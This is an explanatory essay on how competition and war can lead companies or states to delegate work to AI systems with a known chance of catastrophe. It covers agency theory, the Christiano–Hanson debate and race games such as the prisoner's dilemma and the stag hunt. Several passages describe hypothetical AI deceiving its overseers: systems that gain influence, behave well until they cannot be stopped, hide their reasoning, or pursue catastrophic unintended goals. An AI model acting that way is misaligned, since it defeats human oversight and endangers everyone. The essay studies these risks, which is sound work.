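# Delegation to Risky AI under Competition and War, and the Costs It Imposes on Others

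## The question and the terms it uses

Delegation to risky AI is a company's or state's decision to use an AI system that it knows has some chance of acting catastrophically. The decision is hardest when a rival faces it too. Suppose a developer has a system that could take over much of its research. Its own engineers put the chance of a disaster at one in a hundred, but none of them can say what action would cause it. A competitor is about to deploy a similar system. The developer can hold back to work on safety and perhaps lose the market, or it can go ahead. A government at war may face the same choice over a system that would direct its drones, except that holding back could mean losing the war.

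Going ahead can be rational for the decision-maker without being good for everyone else who would suffer the disaster.

### Principals, agents and bystanders

Most of the vocabulary comes from economics. A principal is the person, company or state that chooses to hand a task to someone else, and an agent is whoever carries it out. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave the classic definition of their relationship as a contract under which the principal engages another person to perform a service, and which involves "delegating some decision making authority to the agent". Delegation in this sense requires giving the agent some latitude. For example, a taxi passenger delegates by naming the destination and leaving the route to the driver, but not by dictating every turn. The paper is mainly about companies owned by shareholders and run by managers, and it opens with Adam Smith's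 1776 remark that directors will not watch over other people's money as anxiously as partners watch over their own.

A company that gives an AI system a goal and lets it choose the steps has delegated in the same sense, even though the system is not a person and signs no contract. "Agent" here usually means such a system.

An agency rent is what an agent gains beyond the minimum needed to get it to do a task, because its principal cannot fully observe or control it. Suppose a farmer, the principal, hires a contractor, the agent, to burn the stubble off a field. The farmer cannot stay all day, and so cannot tell whether the contractor is watching the fire or sleeping in the truck. To give the contractor a reason to watch, the farmer may have to promise a bonus for a clean job, which raises the pay above the least the contractor would have accepted for the same work under supervision. That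 difference is the agency rent. An AI system earns no wage, so its rent would take some other form, such as computing time that it uses for its own ends.

The rent is the agent's gain. Jensen and Meckling used a wider measure, agency costs, which includes what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those the principal would have wanted.

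Smoke from the field drifts into the village and makes people cough. The villagers had no part in the deal between the farmer and the contractor, who did not include this harm in the price they agreed on. The harm is an externality, a cost or benefit that a decision imposes on others and that the decider does not count. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, lists externalities among the main reasons why governments intervene in the economy.

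On a dry, windy day the fire could also jump the ditch and burn the village down. The farmer cannot say which gust would do it, but puts the chance at about one in a hundred. This is a known catastrophic risk, which means that the principal is aware of a probability of catastrophe, even if it cannot say which action would cause it. A farmer who lights the stubble knowing the odds is taking a gamble, partly with other people's houses, rather than making the mistake of believing that the ditch will stop any fire.

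Economists usually judge a risky choice by its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. "Better off in expectation" means having a higher expected value.

Suppose that burning today, instead of waiting for rain, is worth $500 to the farmer if all goes well, and that a runaway fire would cost the farmer $200,000. The expected gain is 99% of $500, or $495, and the expected loss is 1% of $200,000, or $2,000, so the farmer waits. Now suppose a buyer offers a contract to whichever of two neighbouring farmers is ready to sow first, which raises the value of burning today to $5,000. The expected gain rises to $4,950, the expected loss is still $2,000, and the farmer burns. A runaway fire would cost the rest of the village $10 million, so burning imposes an expected loss of $100,000 on them with or without the buyer's offer.

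### Where the question came from

The question of AI and known risk came up as a side issue in another dispute. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want), expected humanity to lose control slowly, rather than be overpowered by a malicious system that takes its makers by surprise, as is commonly imagined. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure over short periods. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. As a society hands over more of its decisions to AI, it will get more of what it can measure.

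Christiano also worried about systems that seek influence. Developers keep whatever performs well in training, and performing well is a good way to gain influence, so a system with that aim would pass its tests. At first such systems would make themselves useful. They would stop behaving as intended once society depended so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together. Christiano thought this would probably happen in a period of special vulnerability, and his first example was a conflict between states.

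Two of his passing remarks apply to choices like the farmer's. He thought people would probably understand the danger in general terms but struggle to judge how great it was, and that they might find precautions expensive. He also predicted that any states that slowed down sharply would quickly fall behind, economically and militarily.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He took Christiano to be describing an agency problem. If people delegate twice as much and get roughly twice the value, Hanson reasoned, they should also lose about twice as much to agency failure, and their agents should collect about twice the rent. For Christiano to be right, the losses would have to outgrow the gains until the principals were far worse off, and Hanson knew of no support for that in the academic literature. Economists have found that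 agency problems get harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when outcomes are noisier and when agents can coordinate more easily. They have not found that smarter agents make these problems worse, all else equal. Their models usually assume that the agent is perfectly rational, and the rents in those models are still modest.

Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help to run a kingdom. He doubted that the child would do worse on average with more capable advisers, and he held that anyone who thought AI was a special case had to argue for it.

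Christiano's answer to the illustration usefully shifted attention to the rival kingdom. The child is worse off, he wrote, when the neighbouring king gets much smarter advisers. The competition between the kingdoms then becomes too complex for a child to follow, so the child must defer more and more to its own advisers to keep up. Hanson asked for a concrete model in which two competitors both end up worse off because the pool of agents they choose from has improved. The two never agreed on what they were arguing about. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson recalled being "kind of baffled" when Christiano denied that he had been describing an agency problem, since Hanson had thought that was the whole point.

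Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, challenged the child monarch example on different grounds in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his own protector, Richard III. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Armstrong argued that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom strong institutions will punish for flagrant betrayal, and that nobody can count on such punishment for powerful AI systems. Advisers have overthrown plenty of adult rulers too, and Armstrong did not compare the rates, so his examples leave open whether a wide gap in ability between ruler and adviser makes betrayal more likely. They do count against assuming that a principal's losses stay small when no court can enforce the agreement.

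Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in February 2020, after consulting several economists. They found that agency theory doesn't contradict Christiano but gives him little support. His scenario requires only ordinary agency rents, and the main loss comes later, when AI systems use the influence they gained from those rents. Agency models cover the size of the rents but not what agents later do with them. Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, which they associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the designers of a very capable system wrongly believe they have it under control. The resulting catastrophe is an accident that depends on the designers' ignorance.

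In their ninth footnote, Carlier and Davidson described an alternative scenario that they thought was perhaps more realistic. The principal knows there is some probability that the agent will do something catastrophic, but doesn't know what. Under competitive pressure, maybe in a time of war, delegating could still benefit the principal in expectation while leaving humanity worse off in expectation. They suspected that economic models would confirm that principals take the risk when the competition is strong enough. They added that such models would focus on the negative externalities of risky AI development, and so would fit more naturally in public economics (the field that studies taxation, public goods and what governments can do about externalities) than in agency theory. They then returned to the accident scenario.

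That is a conjecture. In the footnote, Carlier and Davidson did not model the payoffs or probabilities, say how much competition is enough, or cite anyone who had derived the result.

### Four claims in the footnote

The conjecture combines four claims:

1. The principal knows of the risk.
2. Competition can make delegation pay for the principal all the same.
3. Humanity is worse off in expectation.
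4. Externality analysis fits the problem better than agency theory does.

Whether principals know of the risk is a question about actual companies and governments, which modelling cannot settle. Knowledge also comes in degrees. Christiano predicted that people would broadly understand the danger but be unable to say how large it was. If a company believes the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand when it is really one in twenty, its case is partly a gamble, because it knowingly accepted a small risk, and partly an accident, because it did not know the risk was much larger.

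If the claim about competition is only about what can happen, the example of the farmer with the $5,000 contract already establishes it. It is harder to determine how fierce the rivalry must be before a given chance of catastrophe is worth accepting, and how much that threshold changes if the catastrophe would also destroy the principal. The farmer stood to lose $200,000. A government that would perish along with everyone else has far more to lose, unless it expects to perish anyway if the enemy wins, in which case it may have very little. Carlier and Davidson also moved, without comment, from what would benefit a principal to what a principal would do, though leaders sometimes refuse gambles that would benefit them or take ones that would not.

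The principal can gain without humanity losing. A system that works as intended might cure diseases or stop an aggressor, which would also benefit people who had no part in the decision. The size of any harm also depends on what racing is compared with. Suppose that both farmers plan to burn on the same dry afternoon, each with an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of setting the village alight. The danger to the village falls by about half if one of them waits for rain and disappears if both do. So the harm from racing looks about twice as large when the alternative is everyone holding back as when it is only one competitor holding back. Carlier and Davidson do not specify in the footnote which alternative they meant.

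The last claim is about which tools to use. An economist who uses agency theory asks how a principal can get what it wants from an agent at the least cost. The villagers are not parties to the contract, so their losses do not enter the calculation unless the economist adds them. An economist who studies externalities begins with the villagers. That is a good reason to use public economics to study who bears the damage and what might make the farmer take it into account. It is a weaker reason to drop agency theory, because the chance of a runaway fire is partly an agency problem. It depends on whether the contractor stays awake and whether the farmer can find out.

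## What agency theory models and what it leaves out

Economists would use a hidden-effort model to study whether the contractor stays awake beside the farmer's fire. The farmer sees only the field the next morning, and its condition depends partly on luck.

### Where the rent comes from

Suppose the contractor values the sleep lost by staying awake at $60. The field burns cleanly 90% of the time if the contractor watches the fire and 60% if the contractor sleeps. A clean burn is worth $1,000 to the farmer and a patchy one nothing, so watching adds $300 to the farmer's expected return. Both care only about their average earnings. The contractor has no savings, so the farmer can withhold pay after a patchy burn but cannot collect a fine.

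A farmer who could see the contractor would offer $60 for a night of watching and nothing for a night of sleeping, and there would be no agency rent. A farmer who can't see the contractor has to make pay depend on whether the field is clean. Watching raises the chance of a clean field by 30 percentage points, so the bonus for a clean field must be at least $200 for that extra chance to be worth $60. With a $200 bonus, a contractor who watches earns $180 on average. Subtracting the $60 effort cost leaves an agency rent of $120.

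It is also exactly what the contractor could make by sleeping and hoping for luck, since 60% of $200 is $120. The farmer has to make watching at least as attractive as that. Laffont and Martimort, in the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, derive the general formula. If effort costs c, and the chance of a good result is p₁ with effort and p₀ without it, then

rent = p₀c / (p₁ − p₀).

If a sleeping contractor never got a clean field, p₀ would be zero and so would the rent.

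Fines can eliminate the rent. Suppose the contractor has $120 in savings, which the farmer can take if the field is patchy. The farmer can now pay $80 for a clean field and collect $120 for a patchy one. The gap is still $200, so the contractor still watches, but average pay falls to $60, which leaves no rent. If the farmer could take only $50, the rent would be $70. So for a contractor who cares only about average earnings, hidden effort creates a rent only when punishment is also limited.

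The rent can lead the farmer not to pay for effort at all. If a clean field were worth $500, watching would add $150 to the farmer's return. That is more than the $60 that watching costs the contractor, but less than the $180 the farmer would have to pay to get the contractor to watch. The farmer would therefore offer nothing extra, and the contractor would sleep.

*Microeconomics 2* (Ray 2012), a set of lecture notes, shows that better information reduces the rent by adding a second signal of effort. Suppose a neighbour walks past in the dark and has an 80% chance of thinking the contractor is awake if that is true, and a 40% chance if the contractor is asleep. The farmer now pays only if the field is clean and the neighbour thought the contractor was awake. A watching contractor meets both conditions 72% of the time and a sleeping one 24% of the time. A bonus of $125 is then enough to keep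 the contractor awake, average pay is $90, and the rent falls from $120 to $30.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies this framework to systems in which one language model assigns subtasks to others. The supervising model is in the farmer's position. It has not seen all the text that a subordinate model worked from, it cannot interpret the subordinate's internal computations, and the subordinate may reveal its reasoning selectively or not at all. None of that would matter if all the models had the same goals, so the case for using agency theory depends on evidence that goals can diverge. The paper cites simulated tests in which models pursued goals nobody had given them.

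### Why competition between agents doesn't remove the rent

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson at first wrote that agents "will get some rents" when their interests diverge from the principal's and monitoring is imperfect. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asked why competing agents would not bid wages down until no rent was left. Dai had found a lecture model with diverging interests, imperfect monitoring and no rent.

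The two changed "will" to "could", and Carlier replied that eliminating rents entirely would require nearly perfect competition between agents. Dai still wanted a model in which the rent came from imperfect monitoring rather than a shortage of competitors.

The example of the contractor without savings is such a model. Suppose ten identical contractors want the job and one offers to do it for a bonus of $150. The farmer should refuse, because watching would add only $45 to that contractor's expected pay and would still cost him $60, so he would sleep instead. The bonus stays at $200 however many contractors compete. Carlier's reply therefore conceded too much. A model that lets the principal collect fines has no rent even with a single agent, which may be why Dai's lecture example had none.

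Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out the same logic for a whole labour market. In their model, employers catch shirkers only some of the time and can do nothing worse than fire them. If a fired worker could walk straight into another job, firing would be no punishment, so employers pay more than they otherwise would. At the higher wage they hire fewer people, and the risk of a spell without work then keeps employees honest. The lowest wage that prevents shirking is

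w = e + B + (e/q)(b/u + r),

where e is the cost of effort, B is unemployment benefit, q is the rate at which employers catch shirkers, b is the rate at which people leave jobs for other reasons, u is the unemployment rate and r is the rate at which workers discount the future. As unemployment approaches zero, the required wage rises without limit. Unemployed workers would happily take less than the going wage, but an employer has no reason to believe that they would work hard for it.

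Bidding can remove the rent if agents pay for the job in advance. A contractor who pays $120 up front and then earns the $200 bonus nine times in ten makes $60 on average, which just covers the effort. But a contractor who could afford that could also have afforded the fine. Akerlof and Katz, in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?* (1990), noted that employers rarely ask for such payments openly. Employers can instead hold back pay until late in a career, but Akerlof and Katz found this an imperfect substitute because a new employee has little deferred pay to lose.

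Carlier and Davidson thought competition might be stronger among AI systems than among people, since developers can copy a system much more easily than they can train another worker. Competition helps a principal pick the agent with the smallest incentive problem, but it helps less if the candidates are all copies of one system, because they would all face the same temptation. Unlike the farmer, AI developers can also train an agent that doesn't mind staying awake. Such an agent has no cost of effort and so earns no rent, but the developer has to know whether the training worked.

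### What the principal knows

The farmer in these examples knows both actions the contractor might take and the odds that go with each. Carlier and Davidson found that the vast majority of principal-agent models give the principal this kind of knowledge. The modest rents in those models are therefore poor evidence about agents who might do something their principal never thought of.

If the farmer doesn't know that a contractor can get a clean field by pouring petrol on the stubble, the bonus becomes a reward for using petrol. Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, gave a climate example of the same problem. A principal rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide and assumes that it will capture the gas, but the system could also meet the target with a chemical reaction that would indirectly kill everyone. The principal, Garrett wrote, "could end up providing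 incentives to kill everyone". He suggested that such cases get little attention from economists because the conclusion follows so directly.

Unawareness is also a familiar problem for people who write contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) points out that contracts have gaps because nobody can think of every circumstance, and that AI designers leave gaps in reward functions (the scores that a system learns to maximise) for the same reason. Law and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts, so a contractor might know without being told that petrol is out of the question. An AI system would need some way of learning this, and the paper proposes that researchers work on building one.

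A few economists have modelled unaware principals. In one paper that Carlier and Davidson describe, an employer does not realise that a worker can raise short-run results at the expense of later ones. The worker does so and the employer loses. The two gave three reasons for expecting little from more work of this kind:

- The outcome follows directly from what the modeller assumes about the agent's options and the principal's ignorance.
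- People who disagree about AI accidents mostly disagree about whether designers will overlook a catastrophic action, and a model that assumes they will cannot settle that.
- Nobody knows what actions a superintelligent system would have available, so any list of them would be speculative.

Hanson replied that real agency relationships must contain plenty of unawareness, so economists would have had every reason to add it to their models if models without it explained those relationships badly. He thought believers in the accident scenario had to claim either that unawareness of AI is very different from the ordinary kind or that modelling it would be a real contribution, in which case they should produce the models. One of the pair answered that the economists they had spoken to expected to learn little from such models. Hanson replied that supply and demand is also a simple model, yet it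 is useful.

Hanson is right that a model can be useful even when its conclusion is obvious. But that does not answer the second reason on the list, because modelling cannot reveal whether a particular designer has overlooked something. The other side also conceded that the accident scenario requires unawareness on an unprecedented scale, and that this counts against the scenario, though it thought a sudden and massive gap in intelligence could produce such unawareness.

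Known catastrophic risk differs from both full knowledge and unawareness because the principal can put a probability on disaster but cannot list the actions that might cause it. A modeller can therefore vary that probability without guessing what the system would do, and the principal can write a contract against a disaster without naming its cause.

Suppose a shortcut would save the contractor $5 worth of trouble but add one percentage point to the chance that the fire escapes. The farmer doesn't know what the shortcut is, but can refuse to pay the bonus if the fire gets out. With average pay of $180, the shortcut costs the contractor only $1.80 in expected pay, so the contractor takes it. To prevent that, the farmer must raise average pay to about $500. A runaway fire would cost the farmer $200,000, so preventing the shortcut is worth $2,000 to the farmer, who therefore pays the higher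 amount.

If the shortcut added only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of fire, average pay would have to be about $5,000, because the contractor would be even less likely to lose it. That is more than the whole field is worth. The farmer's own expected loss from the fire is only $200, and the job brings in $720 after the ordinary bonus, so the farmer does best to hire the contractor on the old terms and accept the risk. Even without a rival, a principal can knowingly accept a chance of catastrophe because it costs too much to motivate an agent to prevent something rare.

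### Enforcement and the gap in ability

Withholding the bonus works only if the farmer can still withhold it. Armstrong objected to Hanson that economists take such punishment for granted, and Carlier and Davidson agreed that most agency models do. They quoted a standard textbook whose benchmark is a court that enforces every lawful contract perfectly. Economists have also studied contracts that hold without a court because both sides want to keep doing business, but Carlier and Davidson doubted that an AI system too powerful for the police and the army would gain much from repeat business with people.

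They did not think this defeated Hanson's argument. Courts might still be able to enforce contracts if AI systems were about as intelligent as people, or if other powerful systems helped. They also argued, crediting the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that people who could not enforce their contracts with AI systems would promptly notice and stop using the systems.

A commenter on their post gave several reasons to doubt this. People might get no chance to learn from smaller failures, or an AI system might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. People might also notice the problem and carry on because the benefits had so far outweighed the losses. This last possibility matters most when the risk is known, because a company that expects to lose its market by stopping has a reason to keep using a system it knows it cannot hold to account.

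Another commenter thought that Armstrong had taken the word "contract" too literally. Developers usually try to give a system its motives rather than draw up a legal agreement with it, and a system with the intended motives needs no court to keep it honest. This is a fair point about the metaphor, but the principal then depends on the training having worked.

The gap in ability between principal and agent is harder to fit into these models. The contractor in the hidden-effort model is already perfectly rational and has only two options, so a modeler cannot make the contractor more cunning. A commenter on *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* made a similar complaint about Hanson's evidence, noting that economists who assume unlimited rationality cannot study what happens when rationality increases.

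Models in which the agent is more rational than the principal would better test whether smarter agents are more of a problem. Carlier and Davidson found two such models after what they called extensive searching. Hanson said elsewhere that such models existed and did not produce huge extra rents. When a commenter asked for references, he linked to three papers, but the commenter reported that the agent in each was either less rational than the principal or no more rational. Hanson's statement in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have not found smarter agents to be more of a problem may well be correct, but it is weak evidence that they are not if hardly anyone has studied the question.

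### Choosing an agent to influence a rival

So far the farmer has had no competitor. Economists have a theory of delegation between rivals, called strategic delegation, in which a principal gains by choosing an agent whose aims differ from its own. Thomas Schelling described the idea in the 1950s. He observed that a driver who threatens to sue over a car accident may be bluffing, but an insurance company has a reputation to protect in future cases, so the other side takes its threats more seriously.

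John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, applied the idea to companies. In a simple example, two firms sell the same product, which costs $40 a unit to make. The price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of units sold. Each owner hires a manager, who chooses how much to produce. If both managers care only about profit, each firm makes 20 units, the price is $60 and each owner earns $400.

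Suppose one owner ties the manager's pay 70% to profit and 30% to sales revenue. That manager treats a $40 unit as if it cost $28, and so produces more. The rival expects this and cuts its output from 20 units to 16, because producing more would lower the price and reduce its own profit. The manager makes 28 units, the price is $56 and the owner earns $448. If the rival had stayed at 20 units, the owner would have earned $336, so the whole gain comes from the rival's reaction. The table gives one owner's profit for each pair of choices.

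| Owner's choice | Rival has a profit-minded manager | Rival has a sales-minded manager |
|---|---|---|
| Profit-minded manager | $400 | $256 |
| Sales-minded manager | $448 | $288 |

Each owner does better with a sales-minded manager whatever the rival does, so both hire one and both end up with $288 instead of $400. This resembles the model Hanson asked Christiano for, in which the agents available to two competitors leave both worse off. However, the managers here have different aims rather than greater ability.

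The example works only if the rival knows how the manager is paid, believes that the owner won't secretly change it, and responds by backing off. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices, owners prefer managers who care less about sales, which makes the competition gentler.

A developer that hands its research to an AI system may hope to discourage competitors, but it mostly wants the research done faster, which would benefit it even if no competitor knew it had delegated. The managers also pose no danger to anyone. Their customers benefit because the price falls from $60 to $52 when both owners hire aggressively, and the customers gain more than the owners lose. Competition that hurts the competitors can be good for everyone else, so showing that humanity loses requires a separate argument about the risk.

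### Losses to people outside the contract

Carlier and Davidson assigned that argument to public economics, but agency theory can include it too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count other people affected by an AI system among those whose values it should serve, so they would treat harm to a bystander as misalignment even if the owner was satisfied. Economists who study polluters too poor to pay for the damage they cause also model both hidden effort and harm to outsiders.

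The shortcut that adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a runaway fire involves both problems. It saves the contractor $5, but such a fire would cost the rest of the village $10 million, so the shortcut costs the villagers $10,000 in expectation. The farmer puts up with it because the contractor's actions are hidden. If the farmer could see them, ruling out the shortcut would cost $5 and save the farmer $200 in expected losses. The farmer would therefore rule it out, which would also spare the village the added risk, even though the farmer cared nothing for the villagers.

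Suppose instead that avoiding the shortcut would cost the contractor $300. A farmer who could see everything would now allow the shortcut, since $300 is more than the $200 the farmer expects to lose from it. If the farmer had to pay for the village's losses but still couldn't see what the contractor did, the farmer would cancel the job, because the expected damages are far more than the field is worth. Only a farmer who both pays for the damage and sees what the contractor does will have the field burned safely.

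So agency theory can include externalities, but economists who use it usually measure what the principal loses. In a footnote on the accident scenario, Carlier and Davidson noted that agency rents measure the principal's loss, although the accident harms all of humanity. They thought the difference mattered little there because the principal also suffers a catastrophe. It matters much more when the principal knows the odds and still expects to gain.

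## When a principal gains by accepting a known risk of catastrophe

The farmer with the dry stubble stood to gain $500 or lose $200,000, so burning paid only if the chance of a runaway fire was below 500 in 200,500, or about 0.25%. The buyer's offer raised that limit to about 2.4%, so the farmer then accepted a 1% risk.

The private threshold is the highest probability of catastrophe at which the principal still gains by delegating. For a company or state considering whether to delegate to a dangerous AI system, this threshold also depends on what a rival does.

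*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple model in which two principals each decide whether to build an advanced AI system or hold back. Winning is worth W to a principal, losing is worth L, and a catastrophe is worth D, which is negative. If both hold back, each gets 0. If either builds, a catastrophe ruins both with probability q. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

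### When the rival holds back

A principal that builds alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is (1 − q)W − q|D|. Holding back would give it 0. Building therefore pays when

(1 − q)W > q|D|.

Adding qW to both sides gives W > q(W + |D|), and so

q < W / (W + |D|).

Suppose that W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, so that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At a 5% risk, the principal expects 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 from building. At a 20% risk, it expects 0.80 − 1.80 = −1, so it does better to hold back.

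L does not appear in the formula because a principal that is sure its rival will hold back need not worry about defeat, however bad it would be.

### When the rival builds anyway

If the rival builds and the principal holds back, the principal either loses the race or suffers a catastrophe, and its expected payoff is (1 − q)L − q|D|. If the principal also builds, it has an even chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs, and its expected payoff is (1 − q)(W + L)/2 − q|D|. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when the principal compares them.

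With the example's numbers, winning and losing average out to 0, so the principal's expected payoff is −9q from joining and −(1 − q) − 9q from holding back. Joining is better by 1 − q, which is positive for every q below 100%. Even at a 90% risk of catastrophe, the principal expects −8.1 from joining and −8.2 from holding back.

This assumes that joining leaves q unchanged. In practice, a second competitor may make both sides hurry. Suppose that the rival alone creates a 10% risk and that joining raises the total to r. A principal that holds back expects

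0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−9) = −1.8.

A principal that joins expects −9r. That is better than −1.8 as long as r is below 20%.

So the principal weighs the risk it adds, not the total. With these payoffs, it will accept adding at most 10 percentage points of risk whether or not the rival builds, so the rival's decision to build does not make the principal more reckless. The total is higher when the rival builds because the principal's risk comes on top of the rival's 10%.

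That changes if the principal finds defeat worse. With L = −3, holding back costs it 3.6 in expectation, and joining pays up to a total risk of 32.5%. In general, the most risk a principal will add to a rival's q is

(1 − q)(W − L) / (W + L + 2|D|).

The difference W − L is the principal's enmity, or how much worse it finds a rival's victory than its own.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The table again uses the case where q is the same whether one side builds or both do. It gives one principal's expected payoff for each pair of choices, at two levels of risk.

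| Principal's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back, q = 5% | 0 | −1.40 |
| Build, q = 5% | 0.50 | −0.45 |
| Hold back, q = 20% | 0 | −2.60 |
| Build, q = 20% | −1.00 | −1.80 |

At 5%, the principal does better by building, whether or not the rival builds. The same is true for the rival, so they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and each expects a payoff of −0.45, although each would get 0 if neither built.

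At 20%, the principal does best by copying the rival. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. The two stable outcomes are that both sides hold back or both build, since neither side then gains by changing its choice alone. Both sides prefer that both hold back.

The distinction affects what an agreement needs to work. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side would gain 0.50 by cheating even if it were certain that the other would keep its word, so an agreement needs a penalty for cheating greater than 0.50. In the stag hunt, a side that trusts the other has no reason to cheat, so an agreement needs only a way for each side to assure the other, such as inspections. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the name "trust dilemma" for the choice facing states that might race to build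 superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to risk a great-power war and a loss of control over the AI.

Boris Babic and Brian Wong (Fortune, 2026) also compared competition between the United States and China to a stag hunt. In their version, the reward for cooperating was partly the gains from trade and partly avoiding mistakes, such as overestimating a threat or using AI recklessly in a conflict. That bargain is broader than an agreement not to build superintelligence, and the two countries could strike part of it even if they were in a prisoner's dilemma over superintelligence.

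Katja Grace made the argument earlier, with different numbers, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace began with an ordinary arms race in which a side loses 1 by building weapons and the better-armed side takes 10 from the other. Each side should always build. If building were certain to destroy everyone, neither side should ever build. Grace then considered a 50% chance of destruction, in which each side would lose 10. On average, a side gets −1 if it builds alone, −6 if both build and −10 if only the other builds, so each side should do what the other does.

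With Grace's payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below a 45% risk and a stag hunt between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither side should build even if the other does, because the small chance of surviving to enjoy the prize isn't worth the cost of building. The 45% threshold is higher than the 10% one because destruction in this game is only as bad for a side as winning is good, rather than nine times as bad. Grace stressed that the numbers were made up, and argued that nobody can call the situation an arms race without first estimating the real ones.

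The same caution applies to the title *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the post's model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma whenever q is below a threshold. That threshold falls to 1% if a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a ratio the post treats as plausible. Someone who thinks the ratio is nine and the risk is 5% can accept the post's reasoning and still conclude that both sides will race.

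### Choosing a speed

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, modelled a choice of speed rather than a simple choice between building and not building, which few governments face. In the model, one of two countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country can go at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk.

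The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the catastrophic risk.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 80%. That is worth 30% of the 80-point gap between first and second place, or 24. So it accelerates if c is below 24 and keeps to the baseline if c is above 24. If a catastrophe would cost the country 400, c reaches 24 when acceleration creates a 6% risk. The general condition for mutual restraint to be stable is

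(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will bear c whatever it does. The countries are therefore in a stag hunt above the threshold, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, and in a prisoner's dilemma below it.

A country gives up less by holding back in this model than in the LessWrong post's, because it can still come first at the baseline pace. But this model assumes that the baseline pace carries no catastrophic risk, which is optimistic if nobody yet knows how to build AGI safely.

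Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds, with a chance p that AGI does not arrive in any given round. In the meantime, the countries earn returns from lesser advances. If each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < the interim return from restraint minus the interim return from accelerating alone.

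Suppose c is 15, so a country gains 9 in a single round by accelerating. If p is 90%, restraint survives as long as it earns at least slightly more than 1 extra per round. If p is 50%, it must earn more than 9 extra per round. So restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

Restraint may not earn a country anything extra, since accelerating alone may get it better products sooner. It could help if each country threatened to respond to the other's acceleration by accelerating permanently. While AGI is still remote, restraint would then only need to earn more than a race in which both accelerate. This is more plausible, since both would spend more to go faster and neither would pull ahead. However, neither country can punish acceleration it cannot detect, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on being able to verify what the other side is doing.

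In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root (2026) used a related series of games and found that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation.

### When the two sides disagree about the risk

In all of these calculations, both sides use the same figure for the risk, but experts do not agree on one. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace reported a survey of more than 550 AI researchers. Nearly half of them put the chance that high-level machine intelligence would have extremely bad effects, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. With payoffs of 1 and −9, the threshold between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt is 10%, so roughly half of the researchers would fall on each side of it. But they were estimating the danger from the technology as a whole, which may be greater than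 the danger that any one developer would add.

A principal who is unsure of the exact risk can use the average risk in an expected-value calculation. Suppose a developer's engineers think the risk is 1% if their safety methods work and 50% if they do not, and that the methods have an 80% chance of working. The average risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%, so a developer with a threshold of 10% should hold back. If it considered only the most likely case, it would use the 1% risk and build.

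The problem is harder when the two sides disagree about the risk. Suppose one principal believes it is 5% and the other believes it is 20%. The more worried one would hold back if its rival did, but the less worried one will build the AI regardless. The more worried one knows this, so it builds too. One confident competitor is therefore enough to start a race, even if its confidence is unjustified. An agreement might depend more on convincing the less worried side that the danger is real than on building trust.

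### Whether the rival will build regardless

The case for joining the AI race at almost any level of risk depends on the rival building AI anyway. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes one writer who was sure the rival would: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

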